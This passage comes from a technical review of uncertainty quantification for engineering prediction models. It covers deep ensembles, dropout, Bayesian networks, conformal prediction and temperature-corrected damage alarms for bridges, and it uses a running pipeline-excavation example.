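The rule follows from the definition of variance and also holds for sampled Bayesian networks and dropout. Suppose that five members predict 730, 740, 750, 760 and 770 psi for the example pipe, each with a standard deviation of 50 psi. The average variance is 50², or 2,500. The means differ from their average of 750 by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, so their variance is (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400) / 5, or 200. The total variance is 2,700, which gives a standard deviation of about 52 psi.

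Researchers commonly treat the variance of 2,500 as aleatoric (noise) and the variance of 200 as epistemic (ignorance). With the combined standard deviation of 52 psi, the chance that the pipe fails below 600 psi is about 0.19 percent, just under the 0.3 percent threshold for digging.

Leaving out the variances of an ensemble's members is a serious mistake because it can make the ensemble's intervals much too narrow. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares two ensembles on real biomass measurements from space. Intervals of plus or minus one standard deviation should contain about 68 percent of true values. They contained 41.8 percent when the members output only means and 71.4 percent when the members also output variances.

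An ensemble needs as much training compute and storage as all its members combined. A more important limitation is that the members can agree on a wrong prediction because they all lack the same information. Suppose none of the five networks was given the depth of metal already lost to corrosion. For a corroded pipe, they predict failure pressures of 748, 749, 750, 751 and 752 psi, each with a standard deviation of 50 psi. The variance of their means is 2 psi², so the total standard deviation is still about 50 psi and the calculated failure probability is 0.13 percent. If pipes with this much corrosion fail at 680 psi on average, with the same scatter, the probability is 5.5 percent, about forty times higher.

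Adding more members of the same kind to the ensemble would only measure their agreement more precisely. Training some members with other inputs, another strength formula or excavations from another pipeline would help, because their predictions can then differ over the missing factor. Even then, the ensemble cannot reveal an assumption that all its members share.

### What the comparisons found

In 2023, Basora and colleagues compared the neural families on predicting how many flights an aircraft engine had left. They used simulated histories of 54 engines, which NASA researchers built from the flight records of a commercial jet, with 33 engines for development and 21 for testing. They used the same basic network for every method and tuned each method with 60 trial runs. The table includes three variants of variational Bayesian networks, and the ensemble takes five times as long to train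 as a single network.

| Method | Typical error (flights) | Stated standard deviation (flights) | Typical gap between stated and observed frequencies | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 8.3 | 8.7 | 5 points | 1.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.2 | 10.7 | 6 points | 7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5 | 11.3 | 7 points | 6.2 |
| Bayesian, radial | 8.6 | 9.5 | 5 points | 6.8 |
| Bayesian, local reparametrization | 8.6 | 9.0 | 8 points | 8.7 |
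| Bayesian, flipout | 8.2 | 8.6 | 9 points | 20.6 |

The methods were about equally accurate. The ensemble and dropout overstated their uncertainty, with standard deviations about a third larger than their typical errors. The slowest Bayesian variant's standard deviation matched its typical error well overall, but it had the worst calibration because it assigned the uncertainty to the wrong predictions. All the Bayesian variants gave intervals that were far too narrow for long-haul engines, although these were the most common in the training data.

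The method that needed the least computation did as well as any, though the team discarded two of its ten training runs that went wrong. On three engines whose wear went beyond the training data, every method's predictions were slightly more confident than usual.

No method has won in later comparisons either. In 2026, Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets, with five repeats each. When test cases came from the same mix as the training cases, 95 percent intervals from Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles each contained 96 percent of true values on average, and at least 92 percent on every dataset. Gaussian processes averaged 93 percent but fell to 86 percent on the older simulated engines. A statistical test found no reliable difference in interval quality, although seven datasets are too few to show that the methods are equal.

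The size of the stated uncertainty varies much more between studies than the ranking does. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares dropout with a ten-member ensemble on simulated crashes of a bumper beam. The ensemble predicted more accurately, but dropout, trained once with learned dropout rates, produced uncertainty bands that contained every simulated result in five held-out crashes. Five crashes are few, and full coverage may mean that the bands were too wide.

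In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), dropout was instead overconfident, with a typical error 4.3 times its stated standard deviation. The ratio was 3.1 for the ensemble and 1.25 for a Gaussian process, and their 95 percent intervals covered 68 and 90 percent of points, respectively. After the researchers rescaled each method's stated uncertainty using 100 more shapes with known results, the intervals from all three covered about 95 percent of points on new shapes of the same kind.

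An operator could not use the raw dropout figure to decide whether to dig. Suppose a weaker pipe has a predicted failure pressure of 680 psi and a stated standard deviation of 12 psi. Its calculated chance of failing below 600 psi is practically zero. If the true standard deviation is 4.3 times as large, or 52 psi, the chance is about 6 percent.

An average can also hide errors in the places that matter most. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) applies dropout to estimates of stress at points without sensors in deforming metal. In one test sample, the 95 percent intervals contained the true stress at only 53 percent of points. They were too narrow where stress concentrates, which is where cracks tend to start.

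### Tests on real measurements

Most of these comparisons use simulations, but Lawal and colleagues include one long field record, from an inexpensive air-quality sensor beside a certified instrument on an Italian city road in 2004 and 2005. They trained each method to predict carbon monoxide on readings from before December, then tested it on the following 2,573 hours. On held-out hours from before December, the prediction intervals of the four methods they tracked month by month covered 93 to 97 percent of the measured values. From December to March, coverage fell to 69 to 74 percent for the Gaussian process and 77 to 84 percent for the deep ensemble.

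The Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the data, had no advantage here. Almost every winter reading was within the range of earlier ones, but the relation between the sensor's response and the gas had changed, and distance between inputs cannot show that. Strain gauges and bridge bearings can drift in the same way, so an owner should compare predictions with a reference measurement through at least one full year before relying on the stated intervals.

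Full-scale structural data are available from a decommissioned Hawk T1A jet, which researchers at the University of Sheffield shook in a laboratory. They added masses to simulate damage and also removed a panel. Because records of damage are scarce, Peiro and Impraimakis (2026), in *Generative adversarial networks with Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty quantification*, trained a network to imitate the vibration signals. They ran it 100 times per signal with 20 percent dropout in two layers, then divided the spread of the outputs by the signal's strength. This ratio helps them decide which artificial signals to add to the training data. That use is less demanding than a dig decision because only the relative size of the uncertainty has to be right.

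### Strain maps of cracked composites

Cho, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a Bayesian neural network to turn readings from 12 strain gauges into a map of strain across a carbon-fibre specimen. The data came from bending tests on eight specimens, one intact and seven with cracks between 1 and 15 mm long. An optical system measured the actual strain at 168 points. The team compressed each map into eight numbers, which kept about 95 percent of the variation, and trained the network to predict those numbers from the gauge readings.

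The first stage of training was ordinary and gave each of the eight numbers a fixed noise level. In the second stage, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo drew 1,000 sets of weights, and the spread of their predictions gave a second map showing uncertainty about the model. Producing a strain map with its uncertainty took about half a second.

The predictions explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the eight numbers for every specimen. The noise map was highest near the crack tip and along an edge far from the gauges, where some of the training measurements were also abnormal. The model-uncertainty map was also high near the crack tip, and rose and fell with the load. Cho and colleagues suggest checking the sensors where noise is high and model uncertainty is low, and collecting more data where model uncertainty is high.

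The network trained on four of the five tests of each specimen and was tested on the fifth, so it had already seen the same crack in the same specimen. This would not be true of a newly cracked wing. The scale of the second map also depends on settings that the team chose by hand. Before drawing the weights, they divided the noise level by 20, which makes each reading count 400 times as much and narrows the range of plausible weights. Cho and colleagues say the maps are more useful for tracking changes than for their absolute values. An inspector could use them to decide where to look, but not to calculate a failure probability.

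### Pre-trained time-series models

All the models described so far need training data from the problem at hand. *Time-series foundation models* need little or none, because their developers have trained them on large collections of records from many fields, as *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) explains. The owner of a newly instrumented bridge could use one to forecast next week's strain from a few months of readings. The forecast would not estimate damage, and some of these models, such as Timer-XL and IBM's TTM, give only a single value without an uncertainty range.

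The others represent uncertainty in several ways. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), some output the parameters of a distribution, much like a network that outputs a mean and a variance, and some assign probabilities to ranges of values or generate many possible futures. Many recent ones, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM, output selected percentiles, which limits their use for rare events. A model that gives only the 10th to the 90th percentile cannot support a decision that depends on a 0.3 percent probability.

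The same November 2026 study tests popular models on diverse datasets and finds systematic miscalibration that the usual averages often hide. If 90 percent intervals cover 98 percent of tomorrow's values and 82 percent of next month's, the average coverage is still 90 percent. A simple correction, fitted to the earliest 20 percent of the forecasts and applied to the later ones, reduced the average calibration error in 62 percent of model and dataset combinations and helped most where the original error was largest. An owner should therefore check the correction on their own records, separately for each forecast distance.

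### Can a network separate noise from ignorance?

The variance split is attractive because it seems to show an operator where to spend money. In the ensemble example, noise makes up 2,500 of the 2,700. Eliminating the other 200, which comes from limited knowledge, would lower the standard deviation only from 52 to 50 psi, so more excavations look pointless and a better inspection tool looks worthwhile.

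Jiménez and colleagues argue that such conclusions are unsafe because the split counts a model's consistent errors as noise. Suppose the real noise for this group of pipes is 30 psi, and the networks are consistently wrong by 40 psi because they smooth over a sharp drop in strength. Each network's training errors then have an average square of 30² + 40², or 2,500, so it reports 50 psi of noise. Their predictions agree, so the ignorance part stays small. The total is correct, but most of the supposed noise variance would disappear with a better model.

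They demonstrated this with artificial data with a known answer. On one side of the range, the true curve was complicated and the data had almost no noise. The ensemble missed the curve there and reported substantial noise, and its members disagreed little. They then generated 20 fresh datasets and trained 10 networks on each, to measure how much predictions change with the data as well as with the random start. A ten-member ensemble captured only the effect of the random start. The other methods they tried, including ensembles whose members trained on different resamplings of the data, also understated the full variation.

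Other critics argue that the two estimates are so correlated that they give little separate information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which the two ranked images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.88 on one standard set. The paper also reports the reply that noisy cases are often hard to learn as well, so valid estimates should correlate. That is a fair answer to the correlation argument, but it does not address consistent errors.

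Several other studies find that the two parts behave as theory predicts. In the benchmark on simulated engines, the noise part shrank as engines neared failure, while the ignorance part stayed fairly constant. In the strain study, the model uncertainty fell with more training data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which concerns classification, finds that the ignorance part was larger for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the noise part was nearly the same for both. The noise part followed disagreement between human labellers, but only where the training data recorded that disagreement.

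A network has difficulty separating noise from its own errors when its training data contain only one measurement of each case. Repeated measurements of the same case show the noise directly. If an operator runs the same tool past the same defects twice, half the average squared difference between the paired readings is the variance of the tool's random error. This calculation needs no neural network, but it does not reveal a bias that both runs share.

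The strain study also gives some support to the critics. More data should not reduce true noise, but seven of the study's eight noise estimates fell by between a fifth and a third when the training samples per experiment rose from 300 to 900. Most of the fall came before 500 samples, and Cho and colleagues consider the later changes negligible. With fewer samples, however, the network's noise estimates included some uncertainty caused by the lack of data.

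Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on who is assessing it, as with concrete strength, so a network can at best separate the two relative to its own inputs.

The critics have the stronger case in monitoring, where missing inputs and consistent errors are common. The dispute does not affect most dig decisions, because they use the total uncertainty, which is the same however it is split. The advice from Jiménez and colleagues is sensible for deciding what data to collect. They recommend treating the ignorance part as a minimum, checking separately for consistent errors on held-out cases, and using more than one method.

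### Which to choose

The choice usually depends on the size and type of the data, since no family of models is reliably the most accurate or the best calibrated. A Gaussian process is the natural first choice for predicting burst pressure from a few hundred tests. For sizing cracks from many thousands of echoes, it is reasonable to start with one network that outputs a mean and a variance, and to train four more if resources allow.

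| Situation | Choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2,000 cases with a few measured inputs, such as burst tests or simulator runs | Gaussian process | Whether another kernel or length scale changes the decision |
| Thousands of cases, noise that varies between them, little computing time | Network with a mean and a variance | Failed training runs, and cases unlike the training data |
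| The same data, with enough computing for five or more trainings | Deep ensemble whose members output variances | Assumptions that all members share |
| An existing network trained with dropout, which nobody can afford to replace | Monte Carlo dropout | The size of the stated uncertainty against cases with known values |
| A small network on a valuable asset, with specialists available | Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Whether a different prior or noise setting changes the result |
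| Forecasts of sensor readings with little local history | Pre-trained time-series model | Coverage at each forecast distance, and whether it outputs the percentiles that the decision needs |

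## Setting intervals from past errors

Any learned model can understate its uncertainty, and a developer can correct this only by comparing predictions with measured values. *Conformal prediction*, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, does this systematically by setting the width of each interval from the model's past errors. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, works with any model and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

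The developer divides the cases with known true values into two sets and trains the model on one of them. The other is the calibration set, which stays out of training. The trained model then predicts every calibration case, and the developer records how far off each prediction is, ignoring the sign. After sorting these errors from smallest to largest, the developer picks the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

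where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the share of misses that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

Suppose the operator in the running example has excavated 99 defects, cut out each piece of pipe and pressurised it until it burst (the numbers are again invented). For a 90 percent target, k is 100 × 0.9, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 121 psi, the example pipe, with its predicted failure pressure of 750 psi, gets an interval of 629 to 871 psi. If crews instead measured the defects in the ditch and put the dimensions into the strength formula, the "true" pressures would contain the formula's own error, and the interval would cover only the error in sizing.

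Errors on the training cases cannot replace the calibration set, because a model fits the cases it trained on more closely than new ones. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals based on training errors can therefore be far too narrow. But setting cases aside for calibration is expensive when each one requires an excavation. The original form of conformal prediction avoids the split by retraining the model for every candidate value of the new outcome, which is impractical for a large network. The jackknife instead trains the model once for each case, leaving that case out, and uses the errors on the omitted cases. It often gives narrower intervals than splitting the data does, but its coverage is not guaranteed for a limited number of cases.

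### Why the guarantee holds for any model

Split conformal intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration and new cases are *exchangeable*. This means that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases, so their order carries no information.

The proof ranks the new pipe's error, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 old ones. If all 100 errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, which is the interval's half-width, so the interval contains the true failure pressure. The proof does not depend on the model's design or the distribution of its errors. Lei and colleagues also prove that, if no errors tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1 / (n + 1).

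A poor model therefore gets valid intervals that are too wide to be useful. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, trained five networks on bearing vibrations from one test rig and applied them to another. The networks identified which of four conditions was present 24 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the prediction is a label, conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval. The sets reached their 90 percent coverage target but contained 3.0 to 3.8 of the four labels on average, so they would be almost useless to a maintenance crew.

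On railway equipment the sets were much more informative. Track circuits detect trains through an electric current in the rails, and *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a network that sorts their emerging failures into ten types. At a 99 percent target, the sets had adequate coverage for every type and averaged 1.06 labels, so nearly all contained a single failure type. The guarantee still assumes that future failures resemble the calibration cases, so a railway that installed the system on circuits of another design would need to recalibrate it.

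Engineers can ensure exchangeability when the calibration cases are simulator runs, because they can draw the calibration inputs at random from the same range as future ones. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) applies conformal prediction to surrogates in this way. The resulting interval covers the surrogate's error but not the simulator's.

Intervals are harder to set from field records. Idris, Gholinezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Hydrocarbon Production Forecasting*, put conformal intervals on forecasts of oil production from North Sea wells. They also found abrupt breaks in the production record, which they attribute to work on the wells and to power trips. Errors from before such a break may be a poor guide to errors after it.

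Operators excavate pipelines where the model predicts severe defects, so the excavated defects include a disproportionate number whose severity the model overestimated, while those left in the ground include more whose severity it underestimated. An interval set from errors on excavated defects can therefore be badly wrong for the remaining ones, which could still burst. An operator who wants the coverage guarantee to apply to defects left in the ground has to excavate some of them at random.

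### How many excavations a safety level needs

With 99 excavations and a 99 percent target, the half-width is the largest of the 99 errors. At 99.9 percent, the formula calls for the 100th smallest error, which does not exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. The table shows the smallest calibration set that gives a finite interval at each target and its cost at the running example's price of $150,000 per excavation.

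| Target | Smallest calibration set | Cost of the excavations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | $1.4 million |
| 99% | 99 | $15 million |
| 99.7% | 333 | $50 million |
| 99.9% | 999 | $150 million |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | $1.5 billion |

The 99.7 percent row applies to the dig decision, which depends on whether the chance of failure below 600 psi exceeds 0.3 percent. Only overestimates of strength matter here, so the operator should keep the sign of each error, sort the errors from the largest underestimate to the largest overestimate, and subtract the error at position k from the prediction to get a lower limit. With 333 burst tests, that limit depends on a single test, the one in which the model overestimated strength most. Chauhan and Brister's collection of 313 tests would be slightly too small to set this limit.

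The cost in that row equals the cost of a rupture because confirming the threshold probability always costs about as much as one failure. The threshold is the cost of a dig divided by the cost of a failure, and the number of digs needed to confirm it is about its inverse. That expense can be worthwhile for an industry that pools its data over thousands of pipes, or for an operator who has to dig anyway, but never for the sake of one pipe.

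For error probabilities too small to estimate from the data, the operator has to assume a shape for the tail of the errors. The normal and the Student t distribution both fit a 90 percent half-width of 121 psi, so that figure is not enough to choose between them, but their failure probabilities for the 900 psi pipe differed by a factor of more than 50.

The 90 percent guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, so coverage with any one set can be higher or lower, especially if the set is small. For about nine in ten sets of 99 defects, long-run coverage will be roughly 85–95 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically narrows this range to 88–92 percent.

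### Wider intervals where errors are larger

The plain method gives every pipe the same interval of ±121 psi. Duma, Lamminpää and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* that a single width can be too large for easy cases and too small for hard ones.

If the model states a standard deviation for each case, the developer can divide every calibration error by it, find the 90th smallest ratio, and multiply that ratio by the standard deviation for the new pipe. If the ratio is 1.9, a pipe with a stated standard deviation of 40 psi gets an interval of ±76 psi, and one with 90 psi gets ±171 psi. The proof still holds because it depends only on ranking the cases, and the ratios can be ranked just as the errors can. The ratio also measures overconfidence. It would be about 1.64 if the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviations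 were accurate, so this model's standard deviations should be about 15 percent larger.

Scaling intervals helps only if the number used to scale them tends to be larger where errors are larger. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026) tries scaling them by the disagreement among four models. But disagreement can be smallest where an ensemble is most wrong, as with the five networks that had no information about corrosion. Their predictions varied by 1.4 psi for the corroded pipe and by 14 psi for the ordinary one. A factor that gives the ordinary pipe ±121 psi would give the corroded pipe ±12 psi, although such pipes fail 70 psi below the prediction on average.

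Alternatively, quantile regression trains a model to output percentiles directly. For the 5th percentile, the training penalty is 19 times as large for each psi by which the estimate is too high as for each psi by which it is too low, so about 5 percent of outcomes should fall below the estimate. A second output, trained with the reverse weighting, estimates the 95th percentile. The developer then measures how far each calibration outcome lies outside the range predicted for it, counting distances inside the range as negative, and takes the value at position k. If the model gives 640 to 850 psi for a pipe and that value is 15 psi, the corrected interval is 625 to 865 psi. A negative value would narrow the range. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this method to scaling by a standard deviation, because a standard deviation need not be proportional to the percentiles needed for the interval.

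*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compares several of these methods at a 90 percent target and averages the results over 50 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Average width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression without correction | 76.5% | 156.6 |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 72.8 |
| Plain split conformal | 91.8% | 97.9 |
| Conformal with scaled errors | 90.6% | 95.0 |
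| Conformal with separate groups | 93.0% | 106.5 |

Uncorrected quantile regression gave the widest intervals and still had the worst coverage, so its intervals were too wide in some cases and too narrow in others. Scaling reduced the average width by only 3 percent, but its benefit is that it widens the intervals for hard cases and narrows them for easy ones, which the average does not measure. The Gaussian process came within 1.3 points of the target coverage with intervals a quarter narrower than the plain conformal ones. On data that suit a Gaussian process, an owner who wants a coverage guarantee has to accept noticeably wider intervals.

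### Coverage on average and coverage of one asset

Suppose one in five of the operator's defects is in corroded pipe, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 130 psi there and 58 psi in clean pipe. An interval of ±121 psi then contains the true pressure for 96 percent of defects in clean pipe and 65 percent of those in corroded pipe. Overall coverage is 90 percent, so the guarantee holds, but the interval misses the true pressure for 35 percent of defects in corroded pipe, more than three times the intended 10 percent.

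The same pattern is likely wherever difficult cases are rare. *Uncertainty-Aware Pavement Roughness Forecasting Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* notes that errors in road forecasts tend to grow in extreme or under-represented conditions.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. No two defects are exactly alike, so the data never show how much outcomes vary at one exact depth, length and wall thickness. A method that makes no such assumptions has to allow for the possibility that a particular defect behaves differently from similar ones.

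Liu (2026), in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, measured the gap between fleet-wide and single-cell coverage on 124 lithium-ion battery cells in three batches, with about 100,000 charging cycles in total. The model predicted each cell's capacity in the next cycle as a share of its initial capacity. Liu split the cells at random, with 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, repeated this five times and reported the medians. With a 90 percent target, coverage was 90.6 percent over the whole fleet, 78.7 percent in the worst batch and 64.2 percent for the worst cell. More than a quarter of the cells had coverage below 85 percent.

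The worst cell's coverage varied from 47 to 75 percent between the five splits, so the exact figure is uncertain. The intervals were also narrow, at about ±0.2 percent of initial capacity, so a miss would rarely matter in practice. But the cause of the low coverage applies to any monitored fleet. Thousands of readings from one cell are strongly correlated, so the calibration set contained many cycles but only 25 independent batteries. The half-width reflected the typical cell, and cells with larger errors repeatedly fell outside it. Similarly, a million strain readings from one bridge are a sample of only one bridge.

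Coverage fell when the test cells differed from the calibration cells. When Liu calibrated on cells from 2017 and tested on a 2018 batch that was charged differently, fleet coverage fell to 79.9 percent, and one cell's intervals contained the true value in only 1 of 835 cycles. Random splits of the same size gave 85 to 94 percent, so chance does not explain the drop. On eight cells of a different chemistry from another laboratory, coverage was 28.6 percent.

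### Groups, weights and online adjustment

The simplest repair is to calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. In the corrosion example, clean pipes would get about ±95 psi and corroded pipes about ±214 psi. If the example pipe is corroded, its interval would extend down to 536 psi, below its operating pressure of 600 psi. The method works only if the operator knows which group a pipe belongs to before predicting and the calibration set contains that group. It also leaves fewer calibration examples per group. With 20 corroded pipes, there is a one in twenty chance that the group's true coverage is below 78 percent. In the steel study, calibrating groups separately made the intervals 9 percent wider than the plain method did.

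Weighting the calibration cases can correct the interval for a change in the mix of cases. Suppose the operator's next pipeline has as many corroded defects as clean ones. The old ±121 psi would cover only 81 percent of them. If the operator weights each corroded calibration case by about 2.5 and each clean one by about 0.6 to match the new mix, the half-width rises to about 168 psi and coverage returns to 90 percent. This works only if the operator knows the new mix and the model's errors in each kind of pipe are distributed as before. With these unequal weights, the 99 excavations provide only about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

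When conditions drift gradually, a developer can instead give recent errors more weight, for example by reducing the weight of each error by 1 percent with every new one. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound on how much coverage this can lose, but the bound depends on how much the old cases differ from the new one, which nobody knows exactly. The weighting also limits the confidence level a finite interval can have. With a 1 percent reduction, the past errors together never weigh more than 99 unweighted ones, so a 99.9 percent interval is infinite however long the record is.

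Online adjustment changes the width of the interval after every prediction. In a forecast of bridge strain with a 90 percent target, the developer might widen the interval by 9 microstrain after each miss and narrow it by 1 after each hit. The width can settle only when there are nine hits for every miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90 percent even under drift, provided the errors are bounded. The method needs the true value soon after each prediction. A sensor provides this when the model forecasts that sensor's next reading, but the true depth of a crack may not be known until an excavation years later. Online adjustment can also hide damage when the purpose is to detect it, because if the bridge cracks, the misses that should prompt an inspection widen the interval instead.

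Liu tested groups, weights and two model-based alternatives on the batteries. The weights were higher for calibration cells from the same batch, with similar early behaviour and at a similar age, and they limited the influence of cells with long records.

| Method | Whole fleet | Worst batch | Worst cell | Half-width (share of initial capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | 90.6% | 78.7% | 64.2% | 0.19% |
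| Separate batches | 89.9% | 86.9% | 63.1% | 0.22% |
| Weights | 90.9% | 88.4% | 69.4% | 0.21% |
| Bayesian pooling of batches | 95.3% | 91.0% | 83.1% | 0.39% |
| Gaussian process | 96.5% | 93.2% | 78.6% | 0.11% |

Setting intervals separately for each batch corrected coverage in the worst batch but did not help the worst cell, because cells within a batch also differ. Weighting helped both modestly and made the intervals about 10 percent wider. Bayesian pooling did best for the worst cell, with intervals twice as wide as the plain ones. The Gaussian process looks best overall, but Liu reports that its fitting did not converge and attributes its high coverage to an inflated standard deviation. That explanation seems inconsistent with its half-width, which is the narrowest in the table. On the 2018 batch, the Gaussian process intervals became more than twenty times wider than the plain ones.

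None of the conformal repairs worked when the charging changed. The 2018 batch had no calibration cells of its own, so calibrating each batch separately reverted to the plain method. Weighting reduced coverage from 79.9 to 57.5 percent, because the cells that behaved most similarly at first did not have similar errors later. When Liu measured capacity in absolute units, weighting made almost no difference. For the cells from the other laboratory, it raised coverage only to 37.6 percent. Liu concludes that the variety of batteries in the calibration set limits what any weighting can achieve, and that more cycles from the same batteries do not help. An infrastructure owner should therefore collect calibration data from more structures before collecting more readings from each one. Even then, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the guarantee does not extend to inputs beyond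 the range of the calibration data.

### The Bayesian objection

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, argue that a conformal interval is a certificate of coverage and that users should not treat it as a statement of belief about one case. In the example above, the interval for a clean pipe is ±121 psi when a fifth of the calibration defects are corroded, but would be ±168 psi if half were, even though the clean pipes are the same. A Bayesian prediction from a correct model depends only on the relation between a pipe's features and its strength. Datta and colleagues also prove that someone who treats conformal statements as probabilities, and updates them as data arrive, can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

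For infrastructure, the practical objection is that an interval is hard to use in the next calculation. A range of 629 to 871 psi with 90 percent coverage does not give the probability that the pipe fails below 600 psi, which the expected-cost threshold requires. There is also no valid rule for combining the interval with a new reading. Datta and colleagues advise carrying a full predictive distribution through every calculation and using conformal prediction only as a final safeguard.

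Angelopoulos and Bates argue that Bayesian predictions get their coverage from assumptions that are often wrong or impossible to check. They propose using the Bayesian model as the input to conformal prediction, scoring each calibration case by the probability the model assigned to its true outcome. Coverage then holds even if the model is wrong, and if its assumptions are right, the prediction sets are the smallest on average that reach the target coverage. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) makes this computationally practical by reusing samples from the fitted Bayesian model instead of refitting it for each candidate value.

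The critics are right that a dig decision needs a distribution, but operators should not trust an untested one, as noted in the reply. They can meet both requirements by stretching the model's predictive distribution to match the conformal result. If the model gives a standard deviation of 73.5 psi for the example pipe and the calibration cases show that its standard deviations should be 15 percent larger, the corrected value is 85 psi and the failure probability rises from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. The excavations support the 90 percent interval of the stretched distribution, but its tail below 600 psi still depends on the assumption that the errors are normal.

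## Telling damage from weather, traffic and sensor faults

Permanent sensors on a bridge or quay wall deliver readings every few minutes or hours, and any unusual reading could be a sign of damage. Usually the structure is undamaged and the reading changed because of temperature, wind, traffic or load. Such changes are called *environmental and operational variability*.

### How much a healthy structure's readings move

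Farrar, Doebling and colleagues wrote in *Variability of Modal Parameters Measured on the Alamosa Canyon Bridge* (1997) that damage detection lacked a measurement of this normal variation. They struck one span of a disused bridge in New Mexico with an instrumented sledgehammer every two hours for a day and calculated its natural frequencies. The lowest frequency varied by about 5 percent, with changes in the temperature difference between the east and west sides of the deck. The table adds three bridges from earlier studies that Kamariotis and colleagues cite.

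| Bridge | Variation in natural frequencies | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alamosa Canyon, New Mexico | About 5% in a day | Uneven heating of the deck |
| Tamar, UK | Up to nearly 5% | Temperature, traffic and wind |
| Z24, Switzerland | 14 to 18% over nine months | Temperature |
| Claverack, New York | Up to 50% | Frozen supports |

Temperature changes the stiffness of concrete, steel and asphalt, and frost stiffens the ground and the bearings. *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* lists frozen soil as one of the causes of stiffness changes at that bridge. Traffic adds mass, which should lower a bridge's natural frequencies, but the effect is hard to calculate. Farrar and colleagues parked four cars weighing 99 kN in total on a span weighing 703 kN. The added mass alone should have lowered the frequencies by about 6.4 percent, but the measurements did not show this drop.

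Damage often changes a structure's natural frequencies less than the environment does. A 5 percent drop in frequency corresponds to a loss of about 10 percent of stiffness along the whole span, but cracks are local. If the middle tenth of a simple beam loses 20 percent of its stiffness, the beam's lowest frequency falls by only about 2 percent. The same loss next to a support lowers it by less than 0.1 percent. Tufts University's *Effects of Ambient Temperature on Modal Parameters*, a project on a campus footbridge, concludes that the environment can affect these measurements as much as significant damage does.

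The Z24 bridge became a standard test case because engineers monitored it for almost a year and then damaged it on purpose. According to *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge by Frequency Domain Decomposition*, they ran fifteen progressive damage tests before demolishing it in 1998 to make way for a railway.

### From a reading to an alarm

Peeters and De Roeck (2001) used the healthy Z24 data to model each frequency as a function of temperature. If a new frequency falls outside the model's confidence interval, something other than temperature is probably responsible. Most later methods follow the same steps:

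1. Record readings and conditions, such as temperature and load, while the structure is healthy.
2. Train a model to predict the reading from the conditions, along with the spread of its errors.
3. For each new reading, subtract the prediction. The difference is the *residual*.
4. Divide the residual by the predicted spread, and raise an alarm if the result is beyond a limit.

Suppose a bridge's lowest frequency is 4.00 Hz at 10°C and falls by 0.01 Hz for every degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz around that trend (invented numbers). On a 25°C afternoon the model predicts 3.85 Hz and the sensors measure 3.80 Hz. Without the temperature correction, this 5 percent drop from the 10°C value would look like a loss of a tenth of the stiffness. The residual is only −0.05 Hz, or 2.5 standard deviations, so a limit of three standard deviations gives no alarm. The cracked mid-span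 from the earlier example would lower the frequency by 0.08 Hz, or four standard deviations, and would usually trigger an alarm.

Because the method compares a bridge with its own earlier condition, it misses damage that predates the sensors. Its predictions are also unreliable in weather conditions missing from its data.

### Why the spread must also depend on the weather

Most methods correct only the predicted value and use one standard deviation for all conditions. This fails if the scatter of the readings depends on the weather. Suppose the standard deviation for the example bridge is 0.06 Hz in frost and 0.02 Hz in mild weather, and the engineer sets a single limit of 0.09 Hz. In frost, 13 percent of healthy readings would cross it. In mild weather, only 31 percent of readings from the cracked mid-span would cross it, compared with 84 percent for a limit of 0.06 Hz, which is three times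 the mild-weather standard deviation.

With several sensors, the relation between them matters too. The *Mahalanobis distance* d combines all the residuals into one number:

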